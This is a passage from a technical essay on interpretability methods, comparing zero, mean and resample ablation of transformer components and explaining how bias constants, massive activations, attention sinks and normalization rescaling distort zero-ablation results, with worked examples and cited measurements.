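| | Original | Rewritten |
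|---|---|---|
| Component writes | 9 or 11 | −1 or 1 |
| Bias | 3 | 13 |
| Sum in the intact model | 12 or 14 | 12 or 14 |
| Sum after zero ablation | 3 | 13 |
| Sum after mean ablation | 13 | 13 |

Before ablation, the two versions give the same output on every input, but zero ablation increases the loss by 50.5 in the original model and by 0.5 in the rewritten one.

The same holds for vectors. Suppose the bias $b$ enters the residual stream at the same point as the component's output $h(x)$. If we replace $h(x)$ with $h(x) - c$ and $b$ with $b + c$, their sum stays the same, and so does everything that later layers compute from it. But the result of zero ablation changes from $b$ to $b + c$. Mean ablation still gives $m + b$, because $(m - c) + (b + c) = m + b$. Resample and optimal ablation are also unaffected, because their replacement values shift by $-c$ along with the component's outputs.

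Since $c$ can be anything, the damage from zero ablation can be made almost arbitrarily large. With $c = -90$, the component writes 99 or 101, the bias is −87, and zeroing the component increases the loss by 5,000.5, even though the component still makes the same one-bit distinction.

Attention heads in GPT-2 provide a real case. Each head computes its value vectors as $v_j = u_j + b_V$, where $u_j$ depends on the token at position $j$ and $b_V$ is a learned bias. The attention weights sum to one, so the average of the values contains exactly one copy of $b_V$, wherever the head attends:

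$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,(u_j + b_V) = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,u_j + W_O\, b_V .$$

The last term is a fixed vector. One can delete it from every head and add the sum of these vectors to the output bias of the attention layer:

$$b_O^{\text{new}} = b_O + \sum_{\text{heads}} W_O\, b_V .$$

*GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2024) merges the biases in the same way. The widely used interpretability library TransformerLens can do this automatically. Its documentation page *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* gives the formula, with the remark that "it doesn't matter which head a bias is associated with".

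The bias of the normalization step before attention also adds a constant to each head's output, because the value matrix maps it to the same vector at every position. TransformerLens can first fold this bias into the value biases, which it creates in models such as GPT-Neo that lack them. A head can therefore have a removable constant even if its layer has no value bias.

The older TransformerLens loader folded value biases by default, but version 3 keeps the raw weights unless the user turns on a compatibility mode. Zeroing a GPT-2 head therefore removes $W_O b_V$ under the new default but not under the old one, so the same script can give different importance estimates for the same head. Mean ablation gives the same result under both defaults, apart from rounding.

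Folding the value bias into a fixed bias works only if the attention weights sum to one. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS gives each head a learned "sink" that can absorb part of the attention, so the weights on real tokens sum to less than one. The value bias's contribution then varies with the input, so a fixed bias cannot replace it.

### Do the trained weights settle the matter?

One defense of zero ablation is that training produced one particular set of weights, and the rewritten model is only a mathematical construction. This is a good defense if the question is what happens when an engineer deletes a head. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) prune models down to the parts that a single task needs. They point out that zero ablation is equivalent to deleting a component, while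 mean ablation is equivalent to replacing it with a bias term. But even when an engineer deletes a head, keeping the constant adds few parameters. By their count, removing a head from GPT-2 small saves about 197,000 weights, and one mean vector has only 768 entries.

The reply is weaker as a claim about what the head does. For value biases, how the constant is divided among the heads is largely an accident of training. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the attention layer's output, summed over positions. Plain gradient descent updates the layer's output bias in proportion to $g$ and each head's value bias in proportion to $W_O^{\top} g$, where $W_O$ is that head's output matrix. These biases all receive a share of the same correction, and a head's share depends on $W_O$, not on which tokens the head attends to.

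Constants that do not come from a bias parameter are harder to dismiss. Suppose a head attends to the first token in most contexts and writes the same vector $m$ each time, but occasionally attends to a name and writes something else. In the trained model, the head supplies $m$ except when it finds a name. In the rewritten model, a fixed bias supplies $m$, and the head writes nothing unless it finds a name, when it also cancels that bias. The first description is more natural because it matches the head's attention weights. On that description, one can reasonably count supplying $m$ as part of the head's function, but a large zero-ablation effect may then reflect only the loss of $m$ and does not show that the head detects names.

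### Where nonzero means come from

Llama and many other recent models have no bias parameters, the obvious source of constant offsets, but their components can still have nonzero means for at least three reasons.

One source of nonzero means is the shape of the activation function. A ReLU neuron outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so its average output is above zero unless it never fires. GELU allows slightly negative outputs, but positive ones can be much larger. If a neuron's input follows a standard normal distribution, which has a mean of zero, its average output is about 0.40 with ReLU and 0.28 with GELU. Even if $b_1$ and $b_2$ are zero, the MLP's average output is the sum of its neurons' output vectors, weighted by these averages. The effect can be weaker in Llama and similar models, which multiply each activation by a second number that can have either sign.

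Attention also produces nonzero means. Softmax weights have to sum to one, so a head must attend somewhere even when no token is relevant, and many heads then attend to the first token. If every text begins with the same start marker, the value vector there is always the same, because the first position can attend only to itself. The head therefore writes nearly the same vector in many different contexts. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that in LLaMA2-7B, the contributions from the most heavily attended tokens were nearly identical across positions and very similar across inputs.

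The texts themselves also have things in common. In the blog post *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions*, ojorgensen (2023) averaged the residual stream of GPT-2 XL over fantasy, science fiction and sports stories. At layer 29 of 48, the tokens that best matched each average were almost the same for all three genres, with "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive" at the top. After ojorgensen subtracted the model's general average, the fantasy vector matched words such as "Elven" and "enchantment", and the science fiction vector matched "cosmic" and "interstellar". The sports vector only became clearly about sport, matching "scoreboard" and "Wembley", after ojorgensen subtracted the average over stories of many genres. So the sports average had contained one constant component shared by text in general and another shared by stories.

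These averages are for the whole stream rather than single components, but the same post contains evidence that the layers create much of the constant. In GPT-2 XL, the stream vectors of different tokens pointed in fairly unrelated directions at the start and became much more alike after the first layer. ojorgensen guesses that the constant helps the model represent how strongly a feature is present. If the stream contained only that feature, 0.5 units and 5 units of it would be identical after normalization. Adding a large constant vector keeps them distinguishable. The post does not test this explanation of why training produces such means.

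Mean ablation gives the same result wherever the weights store a constant, but the researcher's choice of reference distribution determines what counts as constant. Any content shared across that distribution becomes part of $m$ rather than $d(x)$. In every sentence of the name task, one name occurs twice, so averaging over these sentences would preserve the information that a name is repeated, which the circuit needs to find the right answer. Wang and colleagues therefore took their means over sentences with three unrelated names. They also averaged separately for each sentence template, so that the mean at each position would preserve whether a subject or a verb belonged there.

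### How large the means are

The size of $m$ relative to the variation determines how much of the change from zero ablation comes from the constant. A convenient measure is

$$R = \frac{|m|}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,|h(X)|^2}} = \frac{|m|}{\sqrt{|m|^2 + V}} .$$

$R$ is 0 if the mean is zero and 1 if the output never varies. $R^2$ is the fraction of the expected squared change under zero ablation that comes from removing the mean. This fraction is one half when $R$ is about 0.71, and it is 99% for the 9-or-11 component.

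In *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured this ratio in Qwen3-0.6B at several stages of training. It generally rose as training progressed, most clearly in the early and middle layers. At an early checkpoint, both attention and MLP layers increased it. Later, the increase came mainly from the MLPs, while attention mostly changed the direction of the mean. In deep layers, the mean at first contributed almost nothing to the largest 0.1% of activation entries, but late in training it typically accounted for about 95% of their squared value.

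The constant was large enough to cause problems when Cao and colleagues trained the model with four-bit numbers, which represent small differences between large values poorly. Ordinary four-bit training raised the loss by 2.70% compared with 16-bit training. Separating the mean from the variation before rounding reduced the increase to 1.19%.

The 95% figure applies only to the most extreme entries, and the measurements cover activations that pass through whole layers, not the outputs of individual heads. It therefore doesn't give the constant's share of a typical component's output. The measurements do show that large means can develop during training and need not be peculiar to GPT-2.

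Pruning experiments test the effect of the constants more directly, because they compare removing neurons with and without compensating for their means. When Berisha and colleagues removed half of DeiT-Base's MLP neurons without compensation, accuracy fell from 81.73% to 26.04%. Adding the neurons' mean contribution to the next layer's bias raised it to 66.40%, so the missing constants accounted for nearly three quarters of the drop. This case is unusually favourable to the mean, since the researchers had chosen neurons that varied little. After ten epochs of further training, the two versions reached 80.62% and 80.99%. Training therefore let the remaining weights largely make up for the missing constants, which can't happen in an ablation experiment because the weights are fixed.

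Language-model pruning uses the same remedy. *Fluctuation-based Adaptive Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2023) turns the average activation of each removed channel into a bias, and *Iterative Structured Pruning for Large Language Models with Multi-Domain Calibration* (2026) builds on that method.

In some cases the constants seem to matter much less. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) compares zero and mean ablation of the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Zero ablation lowered the GSM8K score by 40.6 points and mean ablation by 36.3. On arithmetic, the drops were 60.2 and 55.4 points. These differences are smaller than the variation between random samples of the test data. Most of the measured damage remains when the heads keep their mean outputs, so the finding that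 they matter for mathematics does not depend on zeroing those means. Some of that damage could still come from spoofing by the mean itself.

A comparison of this kind works only if each component gets its own mean. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda et al., 2025) instead replaced every ablated unit with one average over all units and layers. Ablating the selected grammatical units lowered accuracy by similar amounts, 7.61% with zeros and 7.88% with the common mean. But for randomly chosen units, the drop was 1.68% with zeros and 5.82% with the common mean. The formula $|a - m|^2 + V$ gives no reason to prefer such an average to zero, because the average can be further than zero from a particular unit's mean.

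## Massive activations and zeros inside attention

Many language models contain a few activation values that are far from zero and hardly vary. Replacing such a value with its mean changes almost nothing, while replacing it with zero removes a large constant. These values allow a cleaner comparison of zero ablation with mean ablation than most component outputs do, because those outputs also have a varying part, and even mean ablation deletes the information in it.

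### A few enormous values

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced the term "massive activation" for certain single entries of the residual stream, where an entry is the value of one dimension at one token position. An entry is massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least around 1,000 times the median magnitude after the same layer. When LLaMA2-7B processes a short sentence, the residual stream after a middle layer has about 40,000 entries, and at most four of them are massive. The largest magnitude is around 2,600 and the median is 0.2.

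Massive activations occur in predictable places. In LLaMA2-7B they are in dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first period or line break. In LLaMA2-13B they are in two other dimensions, and only at the first token. Which token comes first hardly matters. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) tried every token in the vocabularies of seven models as the first token, and more than 98% of each model's tokens produced massive activations.

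Massive activations are also predictable in size. Over 100 long sequences, the largest one in LLaMA2-7B had a mean of 2,556.8 and a standard deviation of 141.0. When a researcher sets it to zero, its mean accounts for 99.7% of the expected squared change, and its variation accounts for the rest. For an activation that barely ranks among the largest 1%, with a mean of −0.14 and a standard deviation of 0.6, the mean accounts for about 5%.

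Sun and colleagues also found that in Llama 2 7B, the MLP in the second of the 32 transformer blocks writes the massive activations into the residual stream. They stay there because later layers add very little to those dimensions, until a layer near the end mostly cancels them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign.

### Zero against the mean

"Massive Activations in Large Language Models" tests what massive activations do by overwriting them once, after the layer where they first appear, and letting the rest of the model run as usual. The replacement is either zero or their mean value over 100 sequences from a separate collection of text. The table gives the perplexity on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, and the average accuracy on five sets of questions. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 5 means the model is about as uncertain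 as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

| | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to the mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

The infinite value probably reflects numerical overflow, but accuracy also collapsed, so the damage is real. In LLaMA2-7B it took at most four zeros.

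Replacing these values with either zero or their mean deletes whatever their small variations conveyed about the input. Replacing them with the mean had almost no effect, so practically all of the collapse under zero comes from spoofing, not deletion. The result is cleaner in the 13B model, because its massive activations are always at the first token. In the 7B model, the researcher has to find the first period or line break before overwriting anything, so the location of the replacement still carries a little information about the text.

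As a control, the researchers zeroed the same number of entries of about median size, and performance did not drop. This shows that the model can tolerate some edits to its residual stream. But the control changes each entry by only a fraction of a unit, compared with thousands for a massive activation, so it doesn't show that zeroing massive activations does more harm than equally large changes to other dimensions.

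A matched control may be impossible. In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for one in two models that combine ordinary attention with linear attention, which takes less compute. In 4,096 cases per model, they never found four other entries at the same token whose removal would change the stream by the same amount, to within 5%.

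### The mean has to be the right one

Su and colleagues also compared zero with a mean, and their results look quite different. They overwrote the four largest entries at the first token before every ordinary attention layer. In the larger model, with 1.4 billion parameters, perplexity rose from 9.50 to 14.73 with zeros and to 14.88 with means. In the smaller model, it rose from 14.61 to 51.97 with zeros and to 19.96 with means. Zeroing four random entries left perplexity unchanged in both models.

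The results probably differ because the experiments took different averages. The 2024 experiment averaged each massive activation over many texts, which gives its usual, very large value. Su and colleagues averaged each dimension over all the tokens in the current prompt. Most tokens have no massive activation, so this average is much closer to an ordinary value, and inserting it removes most of the massive activation. Both procedures replace a value with its mean, but only the first preserves the constant that later layers rely on.

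### Some models tolerate the zeros

The original language-model experiment covered two models from one family and left out the special marker that many models expect at the start of a text. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated it on 18 models, with and without the marker. With the marker, 17 of them had massive activations. These are some of the WikiText perplexities:

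| Model | Intact | Set to zero | Set to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | About 26 million | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 102 | 8.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

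Setting the activations to zero increased perplexity at least tenfold in nine of the 17 models and by no more than about 11% in the other eight. Setting them to their mean was harmless in almost every case. The clearest exception was Gemma-3-4B, whose perplexity rose from 8.47 to 9.00 in the runs without the marker.

The Mistral result shows that zeroing can make a model's predictions worse than uniform guessing. Mistral-7B's vocabulary has about 33,000 tokens, so giving each token equal probability would produce a perplexity of about 33,000. The zeroed model's perplexity is 26 million, about 800 times higher. It must be assigning extremely low probabilities to the tokens that come next, as we would expect if the zeros cause later layers to make wrong predictions.

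Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which models would be badly damaged. Gemma-7B had the worst result, with a perplexity above 10²⁴, while the slightly larger Gemma-2-9B was nearly unharmed, so neither size nor family is enough to predict the damage. They noticed a weak pattern in which zeroing tends to do more harm when massive activations appear suddenly in the first few layers, stay constant through the middle of the model, and disappear suddenly at the end. Gemma-7B doesn't fit this pattern, since its largest values spike in the last layer.

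The method may explain part of this pattern. It overwrites the values only once, where they first appear. This removes a value for the rest of the run if one early layer writes nearly all of it, but if the value builds up over many layers, later layers may add the rest. Massive activations build up gradually in OPT and Phi-2, two of the models in which setting them to zero did no harm. Owen and colleagues did not test this explanation, but if it is correct, a harmless result is weak evidence that the model can do without its massive activations.

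A stronger intervention in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (Li, 2026) supports this suspicion. Li held the three main massive dimensions at zero or at their median after every layer, for all tokens. The loss rose by at least 4.5 in GPT-2, Pythia-410m and Llama-3-8B, which multiplies perplexity by about 90 or more. Doing the same to random dimensions raised the loss by at most 0.18. The single overwrite in the experiment by Owen and colleagues raised GPT-2's perplexity only from 30.42 to 30.57. The number of layers is not the only difference between the two experiments, because Li also changed the tokens that have no massive activations and used only eight sequences.

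### Attention sinks

The main explanation for the damage involves attention sinks, which are tokens that many heads attend to when nothing else in the text is relevant. The sink is usually the first token, though a text can have more than one.

In many models, massive activations help create the attention sink through a process that Sun and colleagues describe. Normalization rescales the residual stream before each attention layer. At a token with massive activations, those few values determine almost the whole result. The normalized vector is therefore nearly the same for every such token in every text, and so is the key that each head computes from it. During training, heads can learn queries that match this key. Setting the massive activations to zero changes the key, so the queries may no longer match it.

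Experiments on Llama-3-8B support this account. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that removing the MLP output that creates the massive activation at the first token eliminated attention sinks throughout the model. When Li suppressed the massive dimensions, average attention to the first token fell from 67.5% to 4.9%.

But the same intervention left the sinks intact in GPT-2 and Pythia, where attention to the first token went from 54.7% to 55.0% and from 64.0% to 71.3%, respectively. The loss still rose sharply in both, so eliminating sinks can't be the only way that removing massive activations harms a model.

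*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) proposes another function for massive activations. A neuron such as a ReLU switches on when its input crosses a threshold, and a very large constant can keep the input far from many thresholds at once. Small changes in the text's representation then switch fewer neurons on or off. In a small GPT model, zeroing the four largest activations reduced accuracy from 63.48% to 25.98% and raised the number of thresholds close to a typical input from 11.65 to 43.09. Zeroing four random activations changed neither figure much. This could explain why zeroing massive activations damages models whose attention sinks survive, although the experiment did not test replacing the activations with their means.

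A model doesn't need massive activations to predict text well if it is trained without them. Sun and colleagues trained several versions of a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch. The standard version developed activations of up to 3,818 and reached a perplexity of 10.1. A version with rearranged normalization steps never exceeded 92, reached 10.0, and had nearly as many sinks. The collapse after zeroing therefore shows only how strongly one set of trained weights depends on a constant.

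### A key of zero still attracts attention

Sinks also affect what happens when a researcher puts a zero inside an attention head. A zeroed key gives its token a score of 0, but a score of 0 does not mean "ignore this token". To exclude a token, a model has to set its score to minus infinity, as transformers do for tokens that come later in the text. If $s_l$ is the score at position $l$, a position $j$ with a zeroed key receives the weight

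$$A_j = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq j} e^{s_l}} .$$

The 1 in the numerator is $e^0$, because zeroing a key makes the token's score 0. This lowers the token's weight if its score was positive and raises it if its score was negative. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* found that in LLaMA2-7B, scores were mostly negative for ordinary tokens and slightly positive for sinks. Zeroing an ordinary token's key should therefore usually increase the attention that token gets.

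Suppose a head assigns a score of 2 to a sink and −4 to each of three ordinary tokens, A, B and C. The numbers are made up, but their signs match those found in LLaMA2-7B.

| Intervention | Weight on sink | Weight on A | Weight on B and C, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| Key of A set to zero | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.22% |
| Score of A set to minus infinity | 99.5% | 0% | 0.25% |
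| Key of the sink set to zero | 94.8% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Query set to zero | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Value of A set to zero | 99.3% | 0.25%, but A contributes nothing | 0.25% |
| Weight of A set to zero after the softmax | 99.3% | 0% | 0.25% |

Zeroing A's key makes the head attend to A about 48 times as much. If A's value is 10, its contribution to the head's output rises from 0.025 to 1.19. A researcher who zeroed the key to hide A from this head would get the opposite effect. Zeroing the sink's key fails in a different way, because the sink still receives 94.8% of the attention.

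One proposal deliberately uses this property of zero keys by adding an imaginary token with a zero key and a zero value to every head, so that attention to the token adds nothing to the head's output. In the example, this token would take 11.8% of the attention. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* reports that a GPT-2 model trained this way still developed massive activations. They disappeared when the extra key and value were learned vectors instead of zeros.

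### Moving a constant into the keys

In models that add a learned bias to their keys, such as GPT-2, the effect of a zero key also depends on an arbitrary constant. Suppose we add the same vector $c$ to the key $k_j$ at every position $j$. For any query $q$, the scores change by the same amount, because

$$q \cdot (k_j + c) = q \cdot k_j + q \cdot c .$$

Softmax ignores a constant added to all scores, so the intact head behaves exactly as before. But a zeroed key still has a score of 0, while the scores around it have moved:

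| Added to every score | Score of sink | Score of A | Weight on A, intact | Weight on A, key zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −4 | 0.25% | 11.9% |
| +4 | 6 | 0 | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| −2 | 0 | −6 | 0.25% | 49.9% |

The same intervention on the same token can thus do nothing or give the token half the attention. Replacing A's key with the average key of ordinary tokens avoids the problem, because the average shifts with the other keys. Llama models have no key bias and rotate each key according to its position, so one can't rewrite them this way. Zeroing a key in these models still gives the token a score of 0, whatever the other scores are.

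### Queries, values and weights

A zeroed query makes every score equal, so the sink gets no more attention than any other token. In the example, the three ordinary tokens' combined share of attention rises from 0.7% to 75%. A head that normally attends mostly to the sink and writes nearly the same vector at every position would instead write an average over the whole text.

Zeroing only part of the query has a milder effect. In GPT-2, the query is the sum of a part computed from the current token and a learned bias. The bias raises or lowers each position's score by an amount that doesn't depend on the current token. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) found that this amount is especially large for the first position. Setting the query bias to zero in every layer reduced average attention to the first position from 56.3% to 25.1%. These averages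 cover the second half of 40-token inputs, where zeroing the whole query would give the first position only about 3.4%. A researcher who reports "zeroing the query" should therefore say whether this includes the bias.

The query bias also helps explain why sinks respond differently across models. Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that many architectures develop sinks without a query bias, so those sinks must arise in another way.

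Zeroing a value or a single attention weight avoids the problems with softmax, because the other weights don't change. For an ordinary token, this removes only the token's contribution. A sink's contribution is mostly a constant, so zeroing its value removes an implicit bias term. In the example, the sink receives 99.3% of the head's attention.

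## How normalization spreads the effect of a zero

Normalization divides every entry of the residual stream by a number $S$ that measures the size of the whole stream. Every component contributes to $S$, so zeroing one component changes the scale at which later layers receive the outputs of all the others, even though the zero itself adds nothing to the stream.

### One zero rescales everything else

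In the earlier example, a head wrote (6, 1) and the rest of the stream summed to (1, 2). Suppose the next layer uses RMSNorm with a gain of one, so $S$ is the root mean square of the entries. The last column shows how the untouched part, (1, 2), reaches that layer.

| Head's output | Stream | $S$ | (1, 2) after normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact, (6, 1) | (7, 3) | 5.39 | (0.19, 0.37) |
| Mean, (5, 0) | (6, 2) | 4.47 | (0.22, 0.45) |
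| Resampled, (4, −1) | (5, 1) | 3.61 | (0.28, 0.55) |
| Zero, (0, 0) | (1, 2) | 1.58 | (0.63, 1.26) |

If $S'$ is the size after the ablation, the model multiplies everything that remains by $S/S'$. This ratio is 1.2 for the mean, 1.5 for the resampled value and 3.4 for zero. One head rarely supplies as much of a real stream as in this example, so the ratios are usually much closer to 1.

To see when the ratio is above 1, let $h$ be the component's output and $r$ the rest of the stream. Removing $h$ reduces the squared length of the stream by

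$$|r+h|^2 - |r|^2 = 2\,r\cdot h + |h|^2 .$$

This is positive unless the component writes strongly against the rest of the stream. A component whose output is at right angles to everything else still adds length, so zeroing it still makes the other outputs look larger. (For LayerNorm, these are lengths after subtracting the mean of the entries.)

The formula also allows a comparison of the three replacements. Take a component whose output goes straight to the final normalization, so that ablating it leaves $r$ unchanged. As before, its output is its mean $m$ plus a varying part $d$ with total variance $V$. Let $\bar r$ be the average of $r$, and let $C = \mathbb{E}[(r - \bar r)\cdot d]$ measure how far the component and the rest of the stream vary together. The average squared length then falls by:

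- $2C$ for resample ablation;
- $2C + V$ for mean ablation;
- $2C + V + |m|^2 + 2\,\bar r\cdot m$ for zero ablation.

Resampling preserves the component's typical size but breaks its link with the current input. Mean ablation also removes the length that comes from the component's variation. Zero ablation removes the mean too, which usually shrinks the stream further, unless the mean points against the average of everything else. In the example, the rest of the stream is always (1, 2), and the average squared length is 42 before any ablation. It stays at 42 under resampling, but falls to 40 under mean ablation and 5 under zero ablation.

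Massive activations are an extreme case. Suppose a token in LLaMA2-7B has a single massive activation of 2,557, and its other 4,095 entries have a root mean square of 0.3. Zeroing the large value makes every other entry about 130 times as large after normalization.

Even a small change in scale can matter because later layers are not linear. A neuron that switches on when its input exceeds 1 stays off at 0.98, but a ratio of 1.05 raises that input to 1.03. In an attention head without query and key biases, the same ratio multiplies both the queries and the keys, so the scores are multiplied by about 1.10. If two positions had scores of 2 and 0, their attention weights change from 88% and 12% to 90% and 10%. These effects can occur at every later layer, even in components unrelated to the one the researcher removed.

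### What happens to a logit

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, worked out how this rescaling affects the model's output. They considered an attention head in the last layer of a model such as Pythia, where the attention heads and the MLP of a layer run in parallel, so only the final normalization and the unembedding come after the head.

Let $x$ be the final residual stream and $u$ the vector that the unembedding uses for the correct next token. Apart from biases, and with the linear parts of the normalization folded into $u$, the token's logit is $x \cdot u / S$. If the ablation changes the head's output by $\Delta h$, the new logit is

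$$\text{logit}' = \frac{(x + \Delta h)\cdot u}{S'} = \frac{S}{S'}\left(\frac{x\cdot u}{S} + \frac{\Delta h \cdot u}{S}\right).$$

The first term in the brackets is the old logit. The second is the change in the head's direct effect, $\Delta\text{DE}$, measured with the old $S$. Subtracting the old logit gives

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE} .$$

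Suppose the correct token has a logit of 12, of which the head supplies 0.3, and that zeroing the head gives a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.05. Then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = 0.05 \times 12 + 1.05 \times (-0.3) = 0.6 - 0.315 = 0.285 .$$

The logit rises by about 0.29 even though the removed head contributed positively to it. Removing the head subtracts 0.3 from the original 12, but normalization then scales up the remaining 11.7 by 5%. At this scaling, removing any head that contributed less than about 0.57 raises the logit.

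A higher logit does not always mean a higher probability, because the rescaling applies to every token. If a competing token had a logit of 11 and the head did not affect it, its logit is now 11.55. The correct token's lead over it has shrunk from 1 to 0.735, while its lead over a token with a logit of 2 has grown from 10 to about 10.2. Whether the correct token becomes more probable depends on how the remaining probability is split between tokens with logits close to its own and tokens with much lower logits.

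The final rescaling multiplies all logits by the same positive number, so it cannot by itself change which token ranks first. It therefore doesn't affect a count of right answers, but it can change the logits, probabilities and loss. Rescaling before earlier layers can affect all of these measurements, because it can change what those layers compute.

### Measurements in real models

Rushing and Nanda were studying self-repair, which they defined as the change in the logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They had expected nearly all self-repair to come from later heads and MLPs. In the example with the logit of 12, the logit rises by 0.285 and the head's direct effect falls by 0.3, so self-repair is 0.585, almost twice the head's original direct effect, even though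 no other component's output changed.

Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio for one last-layer head of Pythia-160M on a million tokens of ordinary text, and kept the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The ratio was above 1 on 100% of these tokens with zero ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 90.66% with resampling. We would expect this order if the head's mean output lengthens the stream. The high figure for resampling suggests that the head and the rest of the stream often vary together. Rushing and Nanda similarly explain that when the head strongly promotes the correct token, other components probably do too, so their outputs point in similar directions.

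This head was chosen because it showed the effect well, and selecting tokens with a large direct effect exaggerates the effect. The percentages therefore do not describe a typical head on a typical token. But the size of the effect in the worked example is realistic, because ablating a last-layer head in Pythia-160M can shorten the residual stream by around 5%.

For another head in the same layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even where the head's direct effect was positive. Only the final normalization could respond to the change, so this result is what the formula predicts. Rushing and Nanda also found that zero ablation doesn't always change the normalization scale more than other ablations do. For one last-layer head of GPT-2 small, zero, mean and resample ablation changed the scale by similar amounts, while for another head in that layer, zero ablation changed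 it more than the other two.

To find out how much normalization matters in general, they resampled heads in several Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models, again on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. They subtracted the changes in all later heads and MLPs from the total self-repair and attributed the remainder to normalization. On average across many layers, this remainder was roughly 30% as large as the head's direct effect.

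That figure depends heavily on how Rushing and Nanda averaged. Some ratios were too extreme for a plain average to be useful, so they counted negative shares as 0 and shares above 100% as 100%. An average of 30% could therefore mean that normalization replaces 30% of the direct effect on a typical token, or that it replaces all of it on 30% of tokens and none on the others. They warn that the figure is directional rather than precise. They also describe it in one place as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. In the worked example, normalization accounts for 100% of the self-repair and 195% of the direct effect.

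### Freezing the normalization

Rushing and Nanda suggest either avoiding zero ablation or freezing the normalization. To freeze it, the researcher runs the intact model, stores $S$ for every normalization step and token position, and makes the ablated run divide by the stored values. The ratio $S/S'$ is then 1 everywhere. In the logit example, zeroing the head now lowers the logit by exactly 0.3.

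Freezing corrects the scale but not the loss of the component's mean output. It also gives later layers vectors that the real model could not produce. RMSNorm always returns a vector with a root mean square of 1 before it applies the gain. In the two-entry example, zero ablation with a frozen scale keeps the untouched part of the stream at its original size, but the resulting input, (0.19, 0.37), has a root mean square of only 0.29.

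Freezing the scale can also hide what some components do. "Confidence neurons" in the last MLP of GPT-2 write large vectors that shift all logits by about the same amount. A uniform shift does not change the probabilities, but the large vector also increases $S$, which shrinks the differences between logits and makes the prediction less confident. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, replaced three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium with their means, and the loss rose each time. The same ablations had no effect in a version of the model they had fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm. Freezing the final normalization during an ablation would therefore probably make these neurons look useless.

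Freezing $S$ instead of recomputing it also changes the estimated size of a component's direct effect. For every attention head in GPT-2 small, Baroni and colleagues compared the usual estimate, which keeps the old $S$, with one that subtracts the head's output from the final stream and normalizes again. The average difference was 49% of the average size of the recomputed effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%. In the model without LayerNorm, the difference was zero.

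They treat the recomputed number as the true direct effect and the frozen one as an approximation. But subtracting a head's output from the final stream is zero ablation along the direct path, so the recomputed number includes the rescaling caused by the zero. In the example with the logit of 12, the head's direct effect is 0.3 with the old $S$ and −0.285 with the new one. The frozen number describes what the head wrote towards the token, while the recomputed number describes what would happen to the logit if that output disappeared and no later component responded. The 49% is best read as a measure of how far these two quantities differ, not as an error in the frozen number.

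The models without LayerNorm avoid the problem altogether, though their loss is slightly higher. After the same amount of fine-tuning, the loss on web text was 3.08 for GPT-2 small without LayerNorm and 3.01 with it, and 2.51 and 2.48 for GPT-2 XL. However, an ablation in such a model tests different weights from the original model's, and the activations can differ too. In GPT-2 Medium, for example, the length of the residual stream vector at the first token grew to about 3,600 with LayerNorm but stayed between about 300 and 500 without it.

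### Self-repair with a frozen scale

If rescaling caused all self-repair, the apparent response of backup heads would disappear when the normalization scale was frozen. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, made it possible to test this on the name task in GPT-2 small. They zeroed the three heads that normally write the name, then ranked the other 141 heads by how much this increased the effect of zeroing each one. A good ranking should put the eight known backup heads near the top.

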